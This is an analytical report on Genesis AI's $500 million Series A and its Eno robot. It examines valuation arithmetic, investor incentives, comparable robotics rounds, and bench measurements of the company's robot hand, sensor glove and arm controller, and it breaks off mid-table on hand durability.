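# Genesis AI's $500 million funding round and its Eno robot

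## The company, the robot and the announcement

Genesis AI is a French-American robotics company whose first product, Eno, is a wheeled robot with two arms and human-sized hands. On 17 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in a Series A round (a start-up's first large financing after its seed money). In the Reuters report *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*, Marchandon and Sterling (2026) ranked the round among the biggest in European robotics.

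Zhou Xian, the chief executive, told Reuters that the money would pay for more Eno robots, more data collection and AI training, and improvements to how the robot handles objects. The company also plans to hire AI researchers, robotics specialists and engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026). Much of the planned spending is still for development, and customers had only a small number of the robots in November, although Colinmaire (2026), in *Genesis AI*, describes the plan as a move from development to commercial deployment.

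### The company

Zhou and Théophile Gervet, the company's president, met as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *機械人丨Genesis AI完成5億美元A輪融資 股東星光熠熠*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Zhou earned a PhD in robotics there. Gervet later worked as a research scientist at Mistral AI, the French developer of language models.

Reports differ on when the two founded the company. OODA Loop's *Genesis AI launches with $105M seed funding from Eclipse, Khosla* gives December 2024, and *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) also gives 2024. AI Brief's *Genesis AI argues useful robots do not need to look human* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider profile, gives 2025. The later date probably refers to the company's public launch, since it worked in secret until July 2025.

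Also in December 2024, Zhou and a large group of academic collaborators released Genesis, an open-source physics simulator. The simulator computes how objects and robots would move, touch and fall, so researchers can test a robot's behaviour without a physical robot. The company shares the simulator's name and now develops the software as Genesis World.

At its launch, Genesis AI (2025) announced plans for a "universal robotics foundation model", a single large AI model able to run many kinds of robot, but no robot of its own. It planned to train the model partly on synthetic data from the simulator. The company has since started building its own robot, and the model it tested in simulation in May 2026 was trained without any simulated data.

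Genesis AI has headquarters in Paris and in San Carlos, California, and its legal name ends in SAS, a French company form. It had roughly 60 employees in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong*. The main dates so far:

- December 2024: Zhou and collaborators release the Genesis simulator. On the earlier dating, this is also when the company begins.
- 1 July 2025: The company goes public about its work and discloses $105 million in seed funding.
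- 6 May 2026: A press release, Genesis AI's *GENE 26.5* (2026), introduces the first public version of GENE, the company's robot-control model, together with a robot hand and a sensor glove for recording human handwork.
- 16 June 2026: The company unveils Eno. In the same month it announces a plan with LG CNS, a South Korean technology company, to assess the robot for manufacturing and logistics.
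- July 2026: Bloomberg reports talks about a new round, and Dina (2026), in *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m*, picks up the story on 24 July.
- 17 November 2026: The company announces the Series A.

### The robot

Eno's base rolls and rotates, and it supports a tower of three flat panels, which Marchandon and Sterling compare to oversized playing cards. The panels fold and unfold against one another to set the robot's height and reach. Eno can adjust both while it works, according to Genesis AI's launch text, *Meet Eno* (2026). It is roughly as tall as a person when unfolded. Fast Company Middle East's *The anti-humanoid* reports that it folds to about the volume of a checked suitcase. The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) calls it a "mobile manipulator", the trade term for this kind of machine.

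The two arms end in hands that copy the size and layout of human ones, each with a camera and touch sensors. Genesis AI designs the hands, motors and gearboxes itself and uses Nvidia's computing chips. According to Humanoid Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands*, a Forbes reporter who saw an early prototype in San Carlos put the payload at roughly 3 to 5 kg per arm and the working battery life at around 4 to 6 hours. The company was still adjusting both figures. If they hold, one arm could lift a small parcel but not a car battery, and Eno would need a recharge or a fresh battery to last an eight-hour shift.

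The company also plans an optional screen on the upper body to show people nearby the robot's intended actions, reasoning and current state. Zhou told Fast Company that he did not want Eno to communicate by speech alone, because talking "has very low information density". The company had not yet built the screen version when Forbes visited. Such a screen protects bystanders only if the intention it shows actually controls the arms, which would need to be tested separately.

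### Wheels or legs

Several of the best-funded companies in the field build humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a person. Figure AI has begun deploying one in a warehouse, and Hyundai and Boston Dynamics plan to make 30,000 of their Atlas humanoids a year by 2028, according to The Next Web. Eno has no head or legs, and Zhou has separate reasons for leaving out each.

Zhou argues against a head because a robot's computer can sit anywhere in its body, so a head would mainly be a place to put cameras. He also says that most people he has talked to cannot picture a very human-looking robot in their home. Daniel Hundt, the head of design, asks what kind of robot a person would be comfortable meeting on the way to the bathroom at two in the morning. Those last two points are about homes, though, which come near the end of the company's list of markets.

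The founders at first debated building a legged humanoid, but found that many potential customers wanted wheels because they use less energy. A two-legged robot has to work constantly to stay upright, and if its power fails it generally falls, which can hurt someone. The Decoder's *There is a great invention called wheels* sets out this argument and adds that the people who make it tend to sell wheeled robots. Zhou also sells wheeled robots, but the point about power holds no matter who makes it, because a robot on a stable wheeled base can stand still without using energy to balance.

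However, Eno cannot climb stairs, and a kerb, a patch of gravel or a hose across the floor is a bigger obstacle to wheels than to feet. Yanko Design's *Forget Humanoids* also summarizes, then questions, the more general argument that a robot with human proportions should fit into factories, hospitals and homes because people designed them around those proportions. Google DeepMind (2026) makes a similar case for its work on humanoids, since life in tight, cluttered spaces requires reaching, bending and balancing. Eno's folding tower provides some of these abilities by lowering the arms to a bottom shelf or raising them to a high one, but it does not let the robot step over a box.

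How much the lack of legs matters depends on the building. Genesis AI's first intended sites are mostly flat commercial spaces. eWeek's *Genesis AI's Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026) argues that legs may matter less there than reliability and running costs. The argument for wheels looks strong in those spaces but much weaker for outdoor work and houses with an upper floor, both of which the company hopes to reach eventually. Zhou seems to accept this, since he told Forbes that a legged version would come later.

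### Why hands are harder than legs

Zhou thinks the hardest problem in robotics is manipulation, which means handling and changing objects by contact. "The hardest problem in robotics is not locomotion," he told Business Insider. Genesis AI's May research post, *GENE-26.5* (2026), explains why by comparing the role of contact in navigation, walking and manipulation. A robot navigating a room divides it into obstacles and free space, and tries to touch nothing. A walking robot touches the ground, but the ground mostly stays put, each step resembles the last, and the robot can often recover from a bad one. In manipulation, contact is the task itself, and the robot has to manage it without knowing exactly how heavy, slippery or stiff the object is.

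When a robot screws a small cap onto a plastic tube, squeezing too hard bends the tube and squeezing too lightly lets the cap slip. A slight tilt at the start jams the thread, and the fingers hide the cap from the camera just when its position matters most. A person corrects for all this by touch and hardly notices.

Errors also add up over a long job. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The robot completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Raising each step's success rate to 99% increases that to about 82%. This model is pessimistic, because real robots can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, but it shows why a robot that looks good at every step can still be useless for a full shift of work.

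Genesis AI has an obvious interest in calling its own speciality the hardest problem in the field, but its rivals' record fits the claim. In June 2026 The Next Web described Agility Robotics' Digit as the only humanoid earning revenue from commercial customers. Digit had earned that revenue by carrying more than 100,000 totes (standard warehouse bins) around a warehouse, which is useful work but requires little finger dexterity.

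### Programmed arms and trained models

Factories have used robot arms to handle objects for decades. This works because engineers remove uncertainty beforehand by programming the arm's path and having the production line deliver each part to the same spot at the same angle. If a part arrives two centimetres to the left, a simple arm of this kind misses it. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote in its report on the company's launch that most industrial robots do a single task or a short series of simple motions, often with software that cannot adapt when conditions change quickly.

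A robotics foundation model generates movements from what it has learned instead of following a fixed path. It takes in camera images, touch readings, the current position of the joints and an instruction in words, then outputs the next stretch of movement and repeats the process with new readings. Engineers train the model on a very large number of recordings of people and robots at work, and it learns the patterns without anyone writing rules for tasks such as turning a wrench. One common design is the vision-language-action system, which the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes as combining sight, understanding and movement. These models are more flexible than programmed arms but harder to predict. An engineer can read a programmed arm's path in advance, but can find out how often a trained model succeeds only by testing it many times.

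A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. An elbow hinge has one, as does a simple pincer gripper, which can only open or shut. A loose object in space has six, three for position and three for orientation. Each of Eno's hands has 20 motor-driven degrees of freedom, so the model has to control 20 finger movements at once, in addition to the arm's.

Teleoperation means a person controls the robot directly, often from a distance. Companies use it to make training data by having an operator do a job through the robot while the robot's sensors record it. Teleoperation can also make a robot look more capable than it is if viewers do not know about the operator.

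A robot performs a task zero-shot if it does so without any training examples of that task. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which engineers take a broadly trained model and train it further on a small amount of data from the task. If every new job requires data collection and fine-tuning, the customer has to set up a small engineering project each time the work changes.

An open-loop test gives the model a recording of what a person saw and measures how far the movement it predicts is from what the person did. The prediction doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model has to respond to the results of its own movements. If it nudges a cup, the next camera image shows the cup in its new place. Real work is closed-loop, and Genesis AI itself calls closed-loop performance the far more meaningful indicator.

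### The claim to test

In May 2026 Zhou said the company was enabling robots to do what only human hands could, "and do it reliably, at scale". Dina quotes him as saying in November that it was working to build a robot that "works reliably in the real world, day after day". He presented reliability as an achievement in May but as a goal in November.

The claim to test is that Eno can do varied human handwork reliably. The work has to be both varied and reliable to be worth much, because a programmed arm already does one job dependably, and a robot that does seven different jobs in a good video may have done each only once.

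Several kinds of evidence bear on this. The price investors paid reflects what people with access to the company expect of its future, which is only loosely connected to what the robot can do today. Bench measurements show how precisely the hand, the glove and the controller work in isolation. Training experiments can show whether GENE improves as it learns from more human work. Simulated tests cover far more situations than a laboratory could set up, but they are informative only to the extent that success in the simulator predicts success outside it. Most of these results come from Genesis AI itself, and those of May 2026 came before the company unveiled Eno.

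Filmed demonstrations at least show physical robot hands handling real objects. But the journalist James Vincent warned on the radio programme Science Friday that robot companies often edit or present their videos selectively, and that an unseen person may be controlling the machine. Customer trials come closest to testing the claim itself. In June 2026, eWeek listed what was still missing for buyers: named customers, a unit price, payload figures, safety validation and evidence that the robot can work a full shift.

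## What the terms of the deal show

A company usually raises its Series A when it has a prototype and a plan but little income. Genesis AI fits that description, although $500 million is far more than usual for this stage. The price is therefore mostly a judgement about the company's future, and how much weight that judgement deserves depends on who made it and what they received in return.

### The price in figures

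A company's pre-money valuation is the value it agrees on with new investors before their cash arrives, and its post-money valuation adds that cash. EconoTimes gives the $3.5 billion as post-money, so the pre-money valuation was $3.0 billion ($3.5 billion − $0.5 billion), and the new investors bought about 14.3% of the company (0.5 / 3.5). If $3.5 billion had been the pre-money figure, the same cash would have bought 12.5%.

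Suppose Genesis AI had 300 million shares before the round (an invented number). A pre-money valuation of $3.0 billion makes each share worth $10, so $500 million buys 50 million new ones. The company then has 350 million shares, worth $3.5 billion in total. A founder with 30 million shares goes from owning 10% of the company to about 8.6%, but the stake is still worth $300 million on paper.

Investors paid $500 million for the new shares. The other $3.0 billion of the $3.5 billion valuation comes from applying the new shares' price to all the old ones.

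The round brings the company's disclosed funding to $605 million, including the $105 million seed round of July 2025. The pre-money valuation is almost 29 times the amount raised in the seed round. Investors attribute the difference to the team, software, hardware and, above all, the company's prospects.

A sensible investor could pay this price for a company whose robot cannot yet do a day's work, even if they thought the company had a high chance of failing. Suppose investors think that in seven years Genesis AI will be worth either $35 billion or nothing. To break even on average, they need the good outcome to have a 10% chance. To average a return of 20% a year, they need a chance of about 36%, which still leaves a chance of about 64% that they lose everything. This calculation ignores later funding rounds, which would shrink their share.

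The price also reflects investors' guesses about the size of the market, the strength of rivals and the founders' ability to raise more money later. Readers cannot tell from the price alone how much of it is based on these guesses rather than on whatever investors learned from private test results.

### The investors

EconoTimes has the fullest list of backers, and Dina, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds which of the large technology companies invested through their venture arms:

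- **Co-leads:** Khosla Ventures and Eclipse, two American venture capital firms, and Premji Invest, which manages money for the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji.
- **Other funds:** Durable Capital Partners, accounts advised by the asset manager T. Rowe Price, and HSG, formerly Sequoia China.
- **State-backed:** Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.
- **Technology companies:** Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Ericsson, all through venture arms, and Zoom.
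- **Individuals:** Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google; Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom; Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo; the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel; and Zach Kirkhorn, formerly Tesla's finance chief.

The list gives no individual amounts, so a famous name on it could stand for a very small cheque.

Many of these investors already had a stake. Khosla and Eclipse also led the seed round, and Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Raises $105 Million Seed From US, China VCs* (2025) lists Bpifrance, HSG, Schmidt and Niel as seed investors. Bloomberg called the mix of American and Chinese money rare in an industry that has split along geopolitical lines.

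Returning investors know the company better than anyone else outside it. Khosla and Eclipse had 16 months to watch it use the seed money to develop robots, and they chose to invest more. Their decision is decent evidence that they had not lost confidence, but much weaker evidence that $3.0 billion was the right price, because an existing shareholder may hardly care about the price.

Suppose an investor owns 10% of the company and buys 10% of the new round, for $50 million. It owns 10% afterwards whether the pre-money valuation was $1 billion or $3 billion. The higher price costs it nothing and lets it report a larger gain on its old shares. If it buys less than 10% of the round, a higher price helps it, because the new investors get a smaller part of the company for their cash. Only a shareholder that buys more than its proportional share of the round has a clear reason to bargain for a lower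 price.

The paper gain can matter to a fund. Eclipse managed about $5 billion, according to the seed-round press release that AAP carried. Its stake in Genesis AI is not public, but a 10% stake held before the new round would now be worth about $300 million, or 6% of that $5 billion.

Premji Invest is a better outside check on the price. It did not lead the seed round, Bloomberg does not name it among the seed investors, and by July 2026 it was reportedly in discussions to lead the new round. A new investor that puts in a large sum loses money if the price is too high. The same is true of Durable Capital and the T. Rowe Price accounts, if they were also new. If the T. Rowe Price accounts include American mutual funds, those funds may eventually provide another check, because such funds regularly publish estimates of their private holdings' value.

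Nvidia's position is different because it also supplies Eno's chips. It can gain from Genesis AI's growth through chip sales even if the shares do poorly, so it can afford to pay more for them than a purely financial investor could. It has also invested in at least two other companies working on robot dexterity, Generalist AI and Agile Robots. Backing several competitors looks like a bet on the whole field, so Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that Genesis AI in particular will win.

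Some of the other investors also probably add less independent judgement of the price than the length of the list suggests, though that doesn't mean the price is wrong. Yuan runs Zoom, so his investment and Zoom's are hardly two separate opinions, and he has also put money into Generalist AI. Bpifrance invests to earn a return, but it also has a public mission to support French business.

### From the July talks to the November price

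Bloomberg reported on 23 July that Genesis AI was in talks to raise about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $3 billion before the new money. Dina wrote the next day that HSG and Northzone, a European venture firm, were considering further investment, and warned that the talks might not lead to a deal.

Nearly four months later, the company announced $500 million at a $3.0 billion pre-money valuation, which matches the July report almost exactly. Premji Invest did lead the round, but jointly with Khosla and Eclipse. Northzone does not appear in EconoTimes' list.

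Robotics companies do not always raise the amount first discussed. Agile Robots, a German maker of robot arms and humanoids, was reportedly in talks in June to raise about $800 million but raised $500 million in November, according to *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Shares tied to AI had fallen sharply by the time Genesis AI made its announcement. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the prospects for building data centres.

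The unchanged price is weak evidence that investors kept their faith in Genesis AI while market sentiment worsened, because they may have agreed on the price before then. Investors in a private round typically agree on a price first, then spend weeks or months checking the company's books and drafting contracts, and the company chooses when to announce the deal. Genesis AI has not said when the parties fixed the price. If they did so in the summer, the November market did not affect the figure announced that month.

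Even a fall in the market after that point might not have changed the price. Exchange-listed shares trade all day, so bad news affects their price within minutes, whereas a private company's shares may trade only once in a year or two, among a few parties who have to keep working together. An investor that reopens an agreed price also risks its reputation with other founders.

The new investors also had fairly little at stake. If they had insisted on a 12% cut, the pre-money valuation would have fallen to $2.64 billion and their $500 million would have bought 15.9% of the company instead of 14.3%. The larger share had some value, but perhaps not enough to justify losing the deal.

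### Other robotics rounds

Investors often judge the price of a company with little income against what others have paid for similar companies. The closest match for Genesis AI is probably Generalist AI, which was also founded in 2024 and develops models for difficult handling tasks. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reported that Generalist AI raised $400 million in June.

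Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes AI models for other companies' robots, was valued at $5.6 billion in late 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026), and its valuation has since more than doubled. The British company Humanoid is valued at only $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

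| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | Revenue or robots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Late 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | Reportedly no revenue as of October 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | – | Bloomberg |
| Neura Robotics | June 2026 | $1.4 billion | About $7 billion | – | Stanciuc |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | – | SiliconANGLE |
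| Agile Robots | November 2026 | $500 million | $8.5 billion | About 2,000 humanoids expected in 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | A small number of robots in customer tests | Marchandon and Sterling |

The valuations for Genesis AI and Generalist AI include the new money. It is less clear whether some of the others do. If Neura's $7 billion was a pre-money figure, for example, its post-money valuation would be $8.4 billion, nearly the same as Agile's.

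Genesis AI's valuation is in the middle of this group. It is 75% above Generalist AI's, perhaps because Genesis AI builds a complete robot as well as a model, or just because the two rounds were five months apart. Agile is worth about two and a half times as much, but it is a much older business. It was founded in 2018 and was on its sixth lettered round, Series F, according to Dotson (2026), in *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation*, and it already sells a force-sensing arm for precise assembly.

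Valuations in this field seem to have little to do with current sales. Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet, but Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays Bloomberg's report that it was seeking at least $1 billion in October at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Skild AI, which also makes software that helps robots learn, was valued at $14 billion in January. In September it announced that its annual run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million, which makes the January valuation up to 140 times the September run rate.

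A company can have a high valuation without having solved the technical problems. When Agile raised its own round, its chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, acknowledged that battery life, weight distribution and the quality of real-world training data were still open challenges.

The comparison therefore shows that $3.5 billion was an ordinary price for a promising robotics company in 2026, but not that the price was right. The rounds share some investors, and each round becomes a reference point for the next, so if investors are too optimistic about robots in general, every valuation in the table is too high.

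### Why the headline can exceed the value of the shares

Shares in most venture-backed companies are not all equally valuable, although the $3.5 billion figure is calculated as if they were. Founders and employees generally hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most familiar of these is the liquidation preference, which lets preferred shareholders take back their original investment before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a disappointing price. If the company does well, they convert to common shares and take their percentage like everyone else.

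Suppose the new investors in Genesis AI have a preference of this kind that ranks ahead of all other claims, and the company is equally likely to end up worth $4.55 billion or $350 million. If it is worth $4.55 billion, the investors convert and receive one seventh of the total, or $650 million. If it is worth $350 million, they take all of it. The average of the two payouts is $500 million, which is what they paid, so the price was fair to them, leaving aside the return they would want for waiting.

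But the company's average value in this example is $2.45 billion, so the headline valuation of $3.5 billion is 43% too high, although nobody has lied or miscalculated. The headline valuation treats the founders' and employees' shares as if they had the same protection as the investors' shares, when they would receive nothing in the bad case.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the size of this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the legal filings of 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, to identify the rights attached to each class of share. They then modeled how each company's value might change and calculated the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid for them.

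Reported valuations averaged 48% above this fair value, and those of 14 companies were more than 100% above it. Common shares alone were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The gap depended heavily on the contract. About 30% of the unicorns had ranked their newest investors ahead of all others, and 15% had guaranteed them a certain return if the company went public. Such terms let a company announce a high price while its investors carry less of the risk. They can also help keep a headline valuation steady in a falling market, because nervous investors can ask for more protection instead of a lower price.

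Applying the 48% average to Genesis AI would reduce its $3.5 billion valuation to about $2.4 billion. This is not an estimate of the company's value, because the study covered American companies from an earlier period and Genesis AI is French. The result for any company also depends on its deal terms, which Genesis AI has not disclosed. If those terms include a simple preference and no special guarantees, the gap could be well below the average.

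Genesis AI has not disclosed any revenue either, or a price for Eno. The company's launch text for the robot, *Meet Eno*, covers production and deployment plans but not cost. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many robots the company would have to deploy to justify its valuation.

If investors eventually valued the company at ten times its annual revenue, which is generous for a machine maker, it would need $350 million a year in revenue to be worth $3.5 billion. At a hypothetical $50,000 a year per robot, that would take about 7,000 Enos working for paying customers.

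## Bench measurements of the hand, glove and controller

Customers would pay for Eno to do work that human hands do now, and Genesis AI wants GENE to learn that work largely from recordings of people. Engineers can't simply copy a person's movements onto a robot because the two bodies differ, a mismatch researchers call the embodiment gap. In May 2026 the company described three pieces of equipment meant to narrow this gap: a robot hand, a sensor glove and a controller for the arms.

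### The embodiment gap

A person unscrewing a small cap rolls it between the thumb and two fingers. A pincer gripper can't roll the cap, so the robot has to twist its whole wrist, let go, twist back and grip again. A five-fingered robot hand can copy the human motion more closely, but if its thumb is a centimetre too short, its fingertips may miss the cap when it repeats a recorded human movement.

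The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) divides the gap between hands into five parts: shape, what each joint command means, what the cameras and touch sensors register, strength and friction, and timing.

Retargeting converts a recorded human movement into joint commands for a robot. At each moment, a typical program searches for the joint angles that bring the robot's fingertips closest to where the person's were, without bending a joint past its limit or pushing a finger through the object. Often no set of angles meets all these conditions, so the result is a compromise. Xin, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Analyzing Key Objectives in Human-to-Robot Retargeting for Dexterous Manipulation* that mechanical differences make it impossible to reproduce human motion completely on a robot hand.

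Much can be lost when a robot hand copies human movements. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting and Residual Policy* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues recorded people handling objects with a motion-capture system accurate to the millimetre, then replayed the movements on four different robot hands in a simulator. An attempt succeeded if the object stayed within 3 cm of its recorded path and, where orientation mattered, ended within 30 degrees of the right angle. Plain replay succeeded 17.1% of the time across the four hands. Adding a trained program that made small corrections during the movement raised this to 79.5%.

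The test with a simulated human hand is more relevant to Genesis AI. Here the hand shapes matched, yet replaying 25,454 one-handed recordings, with slight changes to each set-up, succeeded only 7.3% of the time without corrections and 59.3% with them. The recordings contained positions but no forces. If a finger stops exactly at the surface of a cup, it does not squeeze the cup, and the cup slips. A robot hand of exactly the right shape would have the same trouble unless engineers also had some record of touch.

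### Genesis Hand 1.0

Genesis AI designs its hardware around what it calls a "1:1:1 mapping" between the wearer's hand, the glove and the robot hand, so a bend in a person's finger should correspond to the same bend in the glove's data and in the robot's finger. The company says this effectively removes the need for complex retargeting (converting human motion into robot motion) and makes the transfer of information "near-lossless".

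Genesis AI published no measurement to support that phrase. *Smooth Operator* (2026), which presents a new retargeting method, states that the field has no clear way to evaluate such methods rigorously. Genesis AI could still have a person make a few dozen standard grasps in the glove, replay them on the robot hand, and publish how far the robot's fingertips ended up from the person's and how often the robot kept hold of the object.

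Like the hands on Eno, Genesis Hand 1.0 is human-sized and has 20 powered degrees of freedom. It is direct-drive, a term Pei uses broadly to mean that each joint has its own small motor in the finger or palm, sometimes with a gearbox. The main alternative is to run cables, called tendons, from the fingers to motors in the forearm. Tendons stretch and rub, so the software has to work out where the finger is, whereas a direct-drive joint's angle closely follows its motor's.

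The joints are also back-drivable, so a push from outside can turn them. Mike Xia, whose company sells robot arms, told Asplund in *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* that some factory robots have gearboxes with a ratio of about 250 to 1, and that in a collision all the force lands on tiny gear teeth, which break. A back-drivable finger that hits the edge of a table can give way instead. Soft material covers the palm and fingers to imitate the way skin yields around an object.

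This specification is good but not unusual. Pei finds that leading hands are converging on 20 to 22 powered degrees of freedom. The Sharpa Wave, also human-sized, has 22, as does Unitree's Dex5-S, which reportedly costs about $6,500. Zhou's claim that the company's hand is the industry's most advanced would therefore need support from measurements of force, speed or lifetime. The hand was so new in May that GENE-26.5 still ran on other hand hardware.

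The drawback of direct drive is that a motor small enough to fit inside a finger is weak and has little room to shed heat. Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, put the same model of motor in their own tendon-driven hand and in a widely used direct-drive hand, then had each hold a 5-pound (2.3 kg) dumbbell for an hour. The direct-drive hand drew about twice the current. In a separate test, its finger gave way at 8.7 newtons of pull, compared with 15.3 for the tendon-driven finger (10 newtons is roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar).

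These numbers don't apply to Genesis Hand 1.0, which has different motors. A buyer would still want to know how hard each of its fingers can hold and for how long before the motors overheat, but Genesis AI's launch texts don't include either figure.

### The glove

The glove tracks the fingers electromagnetically. In gloves of this type, small sensors on the fingers measure a magnetic field from a nearby transmitter, and software calculates each finger's position from the readings. Unlike a camera, this method can track fingers hidden behind a hand or a plastic tube, because the magnetic field passes through both. But metal and motors distort the field, and Pei notes that such gloves need calibrating on site. That could be a nuisance for Genesis AI, which wants people to wear the glove while doing their normal jobs, including in factories.

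Touch sensors also cover the glove, and the company says the same sensing can go on the robot hand. This is probably the best part of the design. It supplies some of the contact information that the recordings of Yang and colleagues lacked. Pei also considers it safest to use the same touch sensor for recording and on the robot, since models still transfer poorly between different sensors.

Genesis AI says the glove hardware is 100 times cheaper than "typical options" and that, in internal testing, the glove collected data up to five times more efficiently than traditional teleoperation.

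The first figure, a hundredfold saving, depends on what counts as typical. The Next Web puts the price at roughly $300 a pair, so the comparison must be with something that costs about $30,000. Research gloves with electromagnetic tracking cost only 17 to 21 times as much, at about $5,000 to $6,300 a pair, according to Pei. A complete low-cost teleoperation set-up costs about $28,000, including $5,000 for two robot hands, $7,000 for the controls and $16,000 for two arms. That is close to 100 times the price of the gloves, and The Next Web does compare them with teleoperation set-ups. On that reading, most of the saving comes from not needing a robot during recording, a real advantage that any such glove has. Gloves from Sunday Robotics, which makes a wheeled home robot, cost about $200.

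The fivefold figure is plausible. Pei lists published systems that record people directly and outperform teleoperation by 4.6 times in one study and by 2.4 to 8 times, depending on the task, in another. But these ratios depend heavily on which teleoperation system is the baseline. In one user study, a new method of guiding the robot collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as one teleoperation system and 17.2 times as many as another.

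Genesis AI hasn't disclosed which teleoperation system it used, which tasks people performed, how many took part or how practised they were. It also hasn't defined efficiency, which could mean recordings per hour, usable recordings per hour or usable recordings per dollar. "Up to" suggests that five was the best result, not the average. Even if people did produce five times as many recordings, a robot might not learn five times as much from them. One study in Pei's survey found that about two human demonstrations were as useful as one robot demonstration, and at that ratio the advantage would shrink to about 2.5.

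### Why delay matters more with human data

Every robot moves slightly later than its commands and slightly off target. When a person teleoperates a robot to pour water, they see the jug respond late and learn to start tilting it back early. The recording contains those early commands, so a model trained on it learns to give them too. They work because the model controls the same robot with the same delay.

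A person pouring with their own gloved hand doesn't have to allow for such a delay. The recording shows the hand tilting back at the right moment, so a model trained on it sends the command at that moment, the robot reacts late and the glass overflows. Engineers can add artificial delays during training, but Genesis AI says the real errors are hard to imitate because they change with the arm's position, speed and load. To reduce the errors directly, the company wrote its own controller for its two robot arms, replacing the supplier's.

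It published two comparisons with the supplier's default controller:

| Test | Supplier's controller | Genesis AI's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a circle 15 cm across in 4 seconds | About 20 mm average error | About 2 mm average error |
| Moving one joint smoothly back and forth | About 80 ms delay | 9 ms delay, or about 3 ms when tuned |

The single-joint test used impedance control, in which the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its target, so it yields a little when it meets resistance.

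The circle is about 471 mm around (π × 150 mm), so an arm that traces it in 4 seconds moves at about 118 mm per second. At that speed, a delay of 80 ms leaves the arm about 9 mm behind its target, a delay of 9 ms about 1 mm, and a delay of 3 ms about 0.4 mm.

Delay alone would therefore account for the whole 20 mm only if it was about 170 ms in the circle test, twice what the company measured in the single joint. Otherwise, the rest could come from friction, play in the gears or a controller that holds its target too loosely. The calculation also assumes that the company compared the arm's actual and intended positions at the same instant. If it measured only the distance from the circle's outline, delay would add nothing, because a delayed arm would still follow that outline.

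The improvement looks real and useful. Genesis AI says that a robot's success can depend on a few millimetres, and an arm with 20 mm of error would miss a 1 cm tube cap altogether. But the comparison was with one supplier's default settings, which may be tuned for smooth, safe movement rather than speed. The company also doesn't say how often it repeated either test or how large the worst errors were, and an average error of 2 mm could include moments when the error reached 6 mm.

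The 3 ms figure also covers only the step from command to movement. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, its latest picture can be up to 33 ms old before GENE starts to compute a response. At the speed of the circle test, a target moves almost 4 mm in that time.

### Load, heat and wear

Both controller tests measured the arms, not the fingers. The company doesn't state how much weight the arms carried, and a test of a few seconds is too short to assess heat, wear or breakage. Payload and a full shift of work, two of the gaps eWeek lists for buyers, depend heavily on the hands.

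Pei calls durability the first bottleneck in putting robot hands to work, and cites installers' reports that certain widely used models broke after gripping a 5 kg weight roughly 50 times. Makers rate their leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. A warehouse robot has to pick something up 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, so at that rate a hand would last one to two months. Pei warns against treating this as a replacement schedule, because makers test under different loads and define failure differently.

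Academic tests are usually short. *ORCA* (2025) describes an open-source, tendon-driven hand that grasped a plush toy every four seconds for two and a half hours. Its designers stopped the test then because they considered that sufficient. In *MIDAS Hand* (2026), Zhu, Zhu and colleagues ran a direct-drive hand for two hours and logged its temperature and position error. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports about 200 hours of tests on one prototype, but no single test lasted longer than two hours, and its designers left a rigorous durability study for later.

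Two sets of results come from much longer tests. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports that the hand opened and closed for more than 90 hours without a cable failure. The product page for Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* lists more than 450,000 cycles under various fingertip loads, including 24,000 in which the hand lifted a 5 kg weight.

| Hand | Test | Cycles | Days of warehouse work at 8,000 grasps a day |
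|---|---|---|---|
| *ORCA* | Grasping a plush toy | 2,250 | 0.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Repeated grasping | 5,143 | 0.6 |
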